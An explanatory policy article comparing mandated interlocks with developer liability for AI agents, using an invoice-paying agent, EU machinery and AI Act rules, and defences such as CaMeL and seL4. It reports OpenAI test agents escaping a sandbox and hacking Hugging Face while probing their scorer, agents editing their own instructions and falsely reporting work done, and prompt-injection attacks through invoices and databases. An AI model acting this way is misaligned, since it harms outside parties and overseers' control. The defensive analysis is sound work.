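# Interlocks and liability as ways to make developers limit what AI agents can do

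## What interlocks and liability are, and why agents raise the choice

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents send messages, spend money, run code and change records. What an agent can do depends largely on the company that builds it, and the law has two main ways to push that company to be cautious. It can require interlocks, which are technical blocks that prevent an action unless a set condition holds, whatever the operator or the agent tries to do. It can also impose liability, a legal duty to compensate others after harm occurs. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which leads to safer design before a product goes on sale, and about whether either works well alone.

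### An agent that pays invoices

A furniture maker might use an agent to pay the few hundred invoices it receives each month. The agent opens each invoice in the company's mailbox, looks up the matching order, checks the warehouse record to confirm the goods arrived, and sends a payment request to the bank's software. Each such request to an outside program is a *tool call*. The bank's software moves the money, so something else can intervene between the agent's request and the payment.

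The *developer* is the company that designs and builds the underlying model or the agent product. The furniture maker is the *deployer*, which puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions, such as which accounts it may draw on.

Older AI systems mostly produced text for a person to use. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares them to copilots and agents to autopilots, which take an open-ended goal, draw up a plan and carry it out. This change matters for safety because a chatbot's bad answer does little until a human reads it and acts on it, as *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) observes. Nobody reads the invoice agent's requests before the money is sent. Riedl and Desai cite a real case in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

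The law has long dealt with people who exceed their authority when acting for others. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so legal pressure has to fall on a person or company behind it. That could be the deployer or the developer. The developer often decides, before anyone buys the product, whether it can send payments to unknown accounts.

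### Interlocks: the microwave oven

The switches at the door of a microwave oven are a familiar interlock. They stop the microwaves as soon as the latch releases or the door opens. The cook doesn't have to remember to turn the oven off first, and it stops even if a child opens the door mid-cycle.

United States law requires microwave ovens to have interlocks. The Food and Drug Administration has regulated the manufacture of the ovens since 1971. Under its rule, published in eCFR's *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, every oven must have at least two working interlocks. At least one must be out of reach of any part of the body and of any straight object 10 centimetres long. Neither the failure of a single component nor the servicing that the manufacturer prescribes may disable all of them. If a required interlock fails, a monitor must stop the oven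 from working until someone repairs it. Many of these requirements are meant to keep the interlocks working after the oven is sold. Manufacturers certify their ovens, and the agency tests ovens in its own laboratory, according to FDA's *Microwave Ovens*.

The same agency has received reports of serious burns from water that a microwave had heated past its boiling point and that then erupted from the cup. The door switches don't prevent this, because an interlock stops only the action its designers anticipated. For superheated water, the agency relies on advice about heating times.

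For the invoice agent, an interlock might be a check in the payment software that blocks any transfer to an account not on an approved list until a named employee confirms it. The check works the same way however the agent words its request and however convincing a forged invoice looks. An instruction telling the agent never to pay unknown suppliers would not count as an interlock, because it works only if the agent follows it.

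### Liability and its varieties

Suppose there is no such block, the agent pays $40,000 on a forged invoice, and nobody can recover the money. If the developer has no liability, the furniture maker bears the loss. Liability moves some or all of it to the developer. A developer that expects to pay for such losses has a reason to spend money on *precaution*, meaning any costly step that lowers the chance or size of harm.

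Under *negligence*, a developer is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The furniture maker would have to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as holding first payments to new accounts for confirmation, and show that it would have prevented this loss.

Under *strict liability*, the developer owes compensation whether or not it took reasonable care. A court still has to decide whether the agent caused the loss, but not how carefully the developer worked, which may be the most expensive question to settle in a dispute over complicated software.

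A *design defect* is a fault in a product's design, rather than in its manufacture or warnings, that makes the producer liable. A cracked brake line in one car is a manufacturing fault, while a brake layout that fails in every car of the model is a design fault. An invoice agent that can pay any account in the world, with no way to restrict it, could count as having a design defect because every customer receives the same weakness.

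### A design feature and an incentive

An interlock is a feature of a product. Liability is an incentive that acts on a company and may lead it, among other things, to fit an interlock. A developer may also fit one because customers insist on it or because its engineers think it right. A legislature therefore doesn't have to choose between interlocks and liability.

The comparison is between two legal duties, a duty to fit a safety feature and a duty to pay for harm. The first is a *mandate*, which requires a developer to build in a given safety measure or reach a given level of safety before sale. The microwave rule contains both kinds of mandate. It requires interlocks, and it caps the radiation that may leak from the oven at 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before purchase and 5 afterwards, measured 5 centimetres from the surface. The maker can largely choose how to stay within the cap,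 so a mandate of this second kind leaves the developer some of the freedom that people usually credit to liability.

The two duties differ mainly in who judges the precaution, and when. Under a mandate, a public authority decides in advance that a precaution is worth its cost. Under liability, the developer decides, and a court may later make it pay damages if something goes wrong. Proof that interlocks prevent accidents therefore does not by itself justify requiring them, because liability might have led developers to fit them anyway. If few developers fit interlocks today, the reason may be only that few expect to be sued.

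A promise is neither an interlock nor a form of liability. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, including layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A company that breaks such a commitment may damage its reputation, but the promise alone gives an injured party no grounds to sue.

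### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 brought this choice before the US Congress. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running an internal test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents in the test escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI's premises for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of these, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took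 part in the attack.

No human told the agents to carry out the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to have no solution, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but continued. The numbers are estimates. The investigators concentrated on a single week, worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they say are often unreliable.

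OpenAI had confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. The permitted network connection was to an internal service for installing software packages. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the filters that stop its commercial products from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

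According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, while it was still checking whether customer data was affected.

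Most of the harm to outsiders fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens. The agents also got into OpenAI's research systems, and OpenAI delayed some training runs, but its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which may be more or less than it lost. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, when *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the demand. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

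Each form of liability would treat these facts differently. In late May a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp what the communication meant. That history could matter a great deal in a negligence case but would hardly matter under strict liability. Criminal law fits less well, since some hacking offences require proof of intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

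The episode also exposed weaknesses in mandates. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered it. The sandbox, a technical block of the kind a mandate might require, failed. Afterwards OpenAI imposed strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", a real sacrifice for a developer racing against others. No statute or court had ordered the controls, but OpenAI imposed them only after the harm had happened.

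### Three positions and three disputed facts

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such incidents that covered most of the positions in the wider debate. Roll Call reported that Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to answer for reckless design, which usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk and is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability. For the same accident, a developer could owe nothing under Hawley's standard and the full loss under Ohm's. Several other Republicans were wary of any rule that might slow American companies in their competition with China.

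The bills that followed the break-in include both approaches. The newsletter item *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes one that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government order. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes another that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents.

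Apart from those who want no new law, people in this debate hold one of three positions, and much of their disagreement is about facts. Supporters of mandates want the law to require interlocks on dangerous actions before an agent reaches the market. Supporters of liability would make developers pay for the harm and let them choose the precautions, arguing that developers know their products best. Others want both, with required interlocks as a minimum and liability for whatever the requirements don't cover.

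Liability can improve a design only if the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. That requires someone to trace the harm, win the case and find a defendant with enough money. Tracing alone can be hard. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

Supporters of mandatory interlocks have to show that the interlocks will stay effective. A microwave door poses much the same problem as it did in 1971, but agents gain new tools and abilities within months, so a rule written for one generation may fit the next badly. Deployers may switch off an interlock that slows their work. More capable agents may also find ways around it, as the agents in OpenAI's sandbox did.

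People on each side also claim that their approach has produced safer designs in other industries. These claims are hard to check because the two duties often apply together. An American maker of microwave ovens, for example, has to meet the federal standard and can also be sued over a defective oven, so we can't tell from the safety of its doors alone which duty is responsible.

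## How a hard limit on an agent's actions works

An interlock can stop an agent's action because a language model only produces text, and another program has to turn that text into a payment or an email.

### The path of one payment

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has to pay a timber supplier $4,200. The program that runs the agent sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool. If the model returns text in the format of a tool call, the program reads the tool's name and the details from it, here the payee, account number and amount. No money has moved yet. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the program can execute the call or not.

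In the simplest agents, that application carries out every well-formed request. It sends the payment to the bank with a credential, a digital key that shows which account the application may use, and the bank pays if the key is valid and the balance is sufficient. Either the bank or a checking program that the agent's builder places in front of it can refuse the payment.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built a checker of this kind and describe how an agent would use it to send an invoice to a manager for approval. The model receives only a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. When the model proposes to send the invoice, a gateway adds the caller's identity, writes out the complete request in a fixed form and computes a code from it with a secret key. A rule engine approves or rejects that exact request. A separate executor, the only component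 that can reach the email service, then recomputes the code, checks that the approval is recent and unused, and sends the invoice. If anything in the request changes after the approval, such as the recipient, the codes no longer match and the executor sends nothing. In Ma and Schmid's tests, the executor refused all 25 forged, altered or replayed requests and accepted the four legitimate ones. Looking up the rules took about 15 milliseconds, while a model typically needs at least half a second to reply.

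### Why the rule sits outside the model

An instruction such as "never pay an unknown account" is weaker than a hard limit because the model reads it in the same stream of text as the invoices, which can also contain instructions. An attacker might add a line to an invoice telling any AI assistant that the supplier has changed banks. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Developers train models to ignore such lines, which makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

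Training has become much better at making models resist attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with no outside protection against the same 949 attack cases. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But real attackers adapt, unlike the fixed attacks in such a test. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues that got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past twelve other defences with similar ease.

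Attackers can also keep trying. If each forged invoice had an independent 1.5% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. A check outside the model doesn't depend on these odds if it covers the action.

### Narrow credentials and lists

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's invoices. One reads email, one compares invoices with orders and delivery records, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work. Each runs in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to everything else on a computer). The email agent can open the mailbox but has no access to the bank, so it cannot make a payment even if an email contains instructions to do so. No agent can both approve and make a payment.

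Alhindi tested narrow permissions on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent could call every function, and in 7% when it could call only those its task required. Under attack, the model requested functions outside its permissions 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every request. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available, and narrow permissions stopped 181 of those 248.

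A narrow credential prevents any action outside its scope, even if an attacker completely controls the agent. Setting that scope requires someone to know in advance what the task needs. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which is a best case, and a builder who can't foresee each task would have to grant more. With the narrow permissions, the agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks instead of 68%, though with only 37 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Some designs also limit how long permissions last. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

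Every successful attack used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. A list of allowed recipients would block those payments, but only if the list is correct and the agent can't change it. Alhindi's invoice team shows how such a list can fail. A test email came from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to update the supplier's bank account. The coordinator did so in 7 of 40 runs. No money went to the wrong account, because the approvals came before the change, but the next payment to that supplier would have.

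Alhindi's remedy was to replace the email agent with a simple parser that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 runs of this version, no account changed. The parser works because an invoice has a few predictable fields, but it could not replace an agent that has to answer customers' letters. A list also delays the first payment to any new supplier, because a person has to add the account to it.

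Lists of allowed tools work the same way. A model can draw one up from the user's request before it reads anything else, which is convenient but weaker. In tests by Costa and colleagues, this method cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

### Caps, isolation and delay

A spending cap limits the total loss even if nobody checks whether each payment is genuine. If the cap is *C* dollars a day and the firm notices a fraud after *D* days, it can lose at most *C* × *D*. With a cap of $5,000 a day and a fraud noticed after three days, it can lose at most $15,000, compared with $40,000 for the forged invoice described earlier. The cap has to apply to the combined payments of all agents, because a limit on each payment alone would allow eight payments of $5,000. The drawback is that a genuine $12,000 timber order has to wait for a person to approve it.

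Rate caps protect computing resources in a similar way. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents with no restrictions on their tools, and the failures they recorded included uncontrolled use of resources. Alhindi's system gives each agent a fixed budget of processor time, so an agent that floods a tool with requests uses up its own budget and the others keep running.

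Isolation closes every network route except those the builder opens. It works only if the software guarding the remaining routes has no flaw an agent can exploit. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in the package service, their only permitted way out. Alhindi chose the seL4 kernel partly because of this risk. It has only about 10,000 lines of code, and machine-checked proofs show that it enforces the permissions it is given. But the proofs cover only particular configurations, and Alhindi's prototype, which ran on an emulated machine, was not one of them. Isolation can also make an agent much less useful. An agent with no internet access can't check a supplier's website, and one that pays invoices needs at least a connection to the bank.

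A waiting period gives people time to cancel an action, as when the checking program might hold each payment for a day. This helps only if someone looks at the queue, and it makes the agent useless for urgent work. Reversible actions, such as deleting a record that has a backup, need less waiting than irreversible ones, such as sending an email. Canceling and reversing actions both depend on an accurate record of what happened, which the agent's own account may not provide. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

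When Ma and Schmid's executor rejects a request, it suggests a safer step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval, so the agent can continue the task. On a sample of 50 cases from another benchmark, these suggestions raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

### CaMeL and the tracking of untrusted data

An allowed recipient can still receive a payment that nobody at the firm wanted. Data tracking addresses this by recording where each piece of information came from. FIDES, the version built by Costa and colleagues, labels every value as trusted or untrusted and treats anything computed from a mixture as untrusted. The strictest rule permits a payment only if the decision to pay and all the details are labeled trusted.

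Applying this rule directly would stop the invoice agent from working, because everything the model writes after reading one email depends on untrusted text. The solution is to hide that text from the model that makes the decisions.

The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's timber invoice. A "privileged" model sees only that request and writes a short program to open the email, extract the amount and account, and make the payment. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the values. An interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value and who may see it. Before each tool call, it applies a rule that allows or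 denies the call.

A line hidden in the email can't add a second payment, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. The line could still change the account number, but a rule against paying accounts taken from emails would block the payment. The same rule would block payment to a genuine new account, which is one way such systems become less useful.

The table compares CaMeL with two related systems. All the attack figures come from AgentDojo or an extension of it.

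| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with protection | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off and on; banking tasks, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 1 of 240; 0 of 231 | 66.7%; 37.5% |
| CaMeL without rules, in teams of agents; average of five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9%; 0.2% | 21.6 points lower with CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
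| FIDES; GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 152; 0 | 98.8%; 52.5% (banking tasks) |
| SecureClaw; GPT-4o mini (Ma and Schmid) | 31.5%; 0.6% | 70.1%; 60.8% |

The first row comes from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reran CaMeL on 16 tasks, three times each. For the "without" figure, it switched off only the rules, so the division between the two models still protected the agent. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the program written for the task. The division between the models generally defeats such attacks by itself. The rules deal with the rest, but on these tasks they reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half.

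These drawbacks may become smaller. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, compared with 21.6 points on average. Garby and colleagues also built an agent that always tracks data, and it completed 75% of the banking tasks. It lets the planning model declare some data trustworthy before the agent has read any of it. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

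CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is honest, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks data correctly, but Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter sometimes doesn't. For example, if a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, yet CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret.

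Later systems extend the idea. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. An attacker can't add a new step but may still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs, which lets them enforce rules about order, such as no payment before a delivery check. Their method treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

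### Approval for what the rules can't settle

In the scores for CaMeL and FIDES, a task generally counts as a failure if the rules block a necessary step, though in practice a person could approve that step. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons with agents that lack such rules unfair, because many commercial agents of that kind already ask a person before every consequential action. Using the model o3-mini, they counted how many AgentDojo tasks each kind of agent could finish without asking anyone. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. Their own system, which tracks data and takes the rules into account as it plans, finished 59.1%, so on this measure hard limits make an agent more useful.

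An approval requirement guarantees that a named action waits for a person's consent. This only helps if the person reads and understands the request, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without checking. Asking fewer and better questions helps. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built can ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking about each action.

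### What hard limits miss

These checks don't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea. Alhindi's approval agent can approve a false invoice, and the kernel will allow it. The four attacks that got past Ma and Schmid's system all used permitted actions on the wrong person or object. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, a user told it to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, after an attacker had replaced the contents. Stopping such attacks would require judging whether the request looked genuine, or banning the agent from acting on files at all. A mistake by the model, such as misreading $420 as $4,200, can pass the same checks.

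Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can see private data, and it can change something or send something out. Each agent in Alhindi's invoice team passes this test on its own. Yet text from an email can travel from one agent to the next until it reaches those that can see private records and make payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A line hidden in the database became part of the instructions that one agent passed to another, and the applicants' details also went to an outside address. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack in their tests got past it.

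A builder who knows the whole system can catch some harmful combinations. Alhindi's method finds them before the agents start, but only because the team's structure is fixed, so it wouldn't suit agents that create new agents as they work. A check in one company's software also can't detect that an attacker is collecting the other pieces of a harmful combination through a different company's agent.

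### Who can install which limit

The company that sells an agent may not be the one that trained its model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that companies selling agents largely obtain their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. A company that only trained the model has little control over the payment, because the tool call runs on someone else's computer. It can train the model to refuse some requests, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can also filter the text that passes through or cut off a customer. Alhindi's agents used an OpenAI model, but their limits required nothing from OpenAI.

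The agent's builder has the most control over the limits in this section. The builder decides which tools exist, whether approving and paying are separate functions, and whether every request must pass a check. For example, a builder can ship an invoice agent that pays nobody until the customer lists its suppliers, or one that can pay anyone.

The deployer supplies the facts that the builder can't know: who the suppliers are, how large a normal payment is and which employee may approve an exception. It also issues the credentials, though it can make them only as narrow as the bank allows. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) argues that control moves from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. That seems right for the choice of individual steps but is less true of permissions, since a deployer that no longer watches each step can still withhold the credentials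 for its main account.

A deployer can also undo much of this. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran on an open-source framework, had unrestricted command-line access to their machines, and could edit the files that held their own instructions. Some used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs their own copy gets the effects of the model's training, but has spending caps, recipient lists and approval steps only if they build them.

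## The case for requiring interlocks by law

A developer can currently sell an invoice agent that pays only listed suppliers, or one that can pay anyone. Supporters of mandates would ban the second kind. They borrow much of their reasoning from machine safety, where regulators require guards on saws and presses before anyone gets hurt. European law has adopted that reasoning for machines and some AI systems, but so far has applied very little of it to agents like these.

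### Prevention, competition and inspection

Compensation works well when money can replace the loss. If a developer repays the $40,000 that the furniture maker lost on a forged invoice, plus the cost of sorting out the accounts, the company is roughly as well off as before. But no court award can restore a hand that a worker loses in a press. Agents can also do harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting records that have no backup or disclosing private data. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but it couldn't make the private data that the agents had obtained secret again.

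European product law takes this difference into account. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists machine types that need stricter checks before sale. When the European Commission decides whether to add a type, it must consider how severe the possible injuries are and whether they are reversible. Similarly, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the controls on AI systems to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. On that view, the case for a mandatory interlock is strong for deleting records and weaker for a payment that the bank can recall. A rule that covered every tool call would delay both equally.

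Supporters also argue that without a common rule, careful developers lose business to careless ones. Suppose the invoice agent holds suppliers' bank details, and a developer can add a block that stops it from emailing those details outside the company. The block costs each customer $50 a year in staff time, because someone has to release the genuine messages it holds up. Without the block, a 0.4% chance each year of a leak that does $40,000 of damage creates an expected loss of $160. If three quarters of the damage falls on the suppliers, the customer's expected loss is only $40. The customer saves money by buying the agent without the block, even though the block prevents $160 of expected harm for $50.

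A rule that binds every seller removes that advantage. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls after the break-in, and no law obliged its competitors to do the same. But a developer that expected to pay the suppliers' $120 would also have a reason to fit the block, so this argument favours a mandate over liability where developers expect to pay less than the full amount.

The clearest advantage of a mandate is probably that inspectors can test a safety feature on a product that has never harmed anyone, as the Food and Drug Administration does with microwave ovens. For a payment check, an inspector could submit forged, altered and repeated requests and count how many get through, much as Ma and Schmid tested their executor. A fixed test is a weaker measure of how well a model resists hidden instructions, because attackers adapt.

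Inspectors can also act before anyone has suffered a loss, whereas compensation can normally be claimed only afterwards. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, national authorities can make a manufacturer correct, withdraw or recall a machine that presents a risk, even if it meets all the safety requirements. But inspectors can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, and many agent failures come from unexpected combinations of permitted steps.

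### Why warnings come last

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to apply three safety principles "in the order given". They must first eliminate hazards through the machine's design or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. They must then take protective measures against the risks that remain. Finally, they must inform users of any risk that is still left and of any training or protective equipment they need.

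The furniture maker might have a press that squeezes glued panels together. Its designer should first consider whether it needs enough force to crush a hand. If a weaker press would bond the panels just as well, using one removes that hazard, and nobody has to maintain a safety device. If the press needs the force, the designer can put it behind a movable guard. The regulation's requirements for such a guard describe an interlock. The press must not start until the guard is closed, and opening the guard must trigger a stop command. If a worker could reach the press before it stopped, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. A missing or failed guard component must stop the press or prevent it from starting. The manufacturer relies on a warning sign only for risks that the design and the guard don't remove.

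Warnings come last because they leave the machine as dangerous as before. A warning helps only if the worker reads it, remembers it at the end of a long shift and obeys it when the manager wants the order finished, and it doesn't protect a visitor who never saw it. A guard protects people who aren't paying attention, but unlike a press that is too weak to injure anyone, it stops protecting them if it breaks or if workers remove it, as they sometimes do when it slows them down.

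The regulation limits reliance on human attention in other ways too. Designers have to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and an emergency stop must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

The same order can guide the design of an invoice agent. The builder would first remove powers the agent doesn't need, as Alhindi did by giving the agent that reads email no access to the bank. The builder would then add checks on the remaining powers, such as holding each first payment to a new account until an employee confirms it. Warnings would come last, including a note in the manual that invoices may contain hidden instructions and an instruction to the model never to pay unknown accounts.

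By this reasoning, an interlock is second best to removing the dangerous power, so a regulator should first consider whether the agent needs that power at all. This question is easier to answer for a press, which does one job, than for an agent that its developer sells for almost any office task.

### The AI Act's design duties

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar order to *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category defined mostly by what a system is for. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, roughly the developer that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must then add "mitigation and control measures" for risks it cannot eliminate.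 It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

This duty is weaker than the one for machines. Article 9 lists the measures in the same order but does not explicitly require providers to apply them in that order. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider is usually the first to make that judgment. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. Still, the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, which an inspector can check.

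If the invoice agent were high-risk, its provider would have to consider fraud through forged invoices, because it is easy to foresee, and reduce that risk by design where feasible. Restricting payments to listed accounts is clearly feasible, so a provider that only printed a warning would have difficulty defending that choice to a regulator, and perhaps later to a court.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of the invoice agent might therefore tell the furniture maker to have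 an employee review payments, and build very little oversight into the agent itself.

When an agent acts in seconds, a stop button can prevent further payments but doesn't recover those already made. The Machinery Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup for much the same reason, since a worker may not reach the button in time. Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too heavily on the system, but awareness alone may not keep someone alert while reviewing several hundred invoices.

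The third design duty concerns errors and attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A forged invoice with a hidden instruction seems to be such an input. The article permits backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness but doesn't require them. The Commission is also supposed to encourage others to develop ways of measuring robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding duties for general-purpose models.

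### A robot's task and movement space

One rule in the Machinery Regulation is closer to what supporters of interlocks want for agents. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

For example, the manufacturer of a sanding robot in the furniture workshop could define its task as sanding table tops and its movement space as the area above the workbench. The robot may learn to vary its pressure or path within that space, but the control system must prevent any learned movement that would swing the arm across the walkway. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict every path the robot might learn, because the limit applies to all of them.

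A related rule requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Shapira and colleagues studied agents that could edit the files containing their own instructions. Those agents would have violated an equivalent rule for software if the edits could lead to harm.

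According to the European Parliament's summary, the regulation also requires independent assessment before sale for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer of the sanding robot could not approve such a component on its own.

For an invoice agent, the equivalent of a robot's movement space would be a list of permitted tools, accounts and amounts. Defining the task is harder, because a robot's manufacturer can describe a task such as sanding before sale, while a deployer may give an agent a new task every day in a single sentence. The agent's developer could fix only the outer limits and let each deployer narrow them, though wide outer limits would offer little protection.

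The regulation defines machinery, with few exceptions, as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. It can therefore cover software that controls the sanding robot, but not the invoice agent, which controls only a bank account.

### What applies now

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 9, 14 and 15 are therefore law, but no provider has to comply with them yet.

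| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, including the limit on task and movement space | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems used in listed areas, such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

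The July amendments also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Under the original Act, high-risk AI in a machine would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation directly. Now the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the maker of the sanding robot will mostly follow one law. The limit on task and movement space doesn't depend on those additions and still starts in January.

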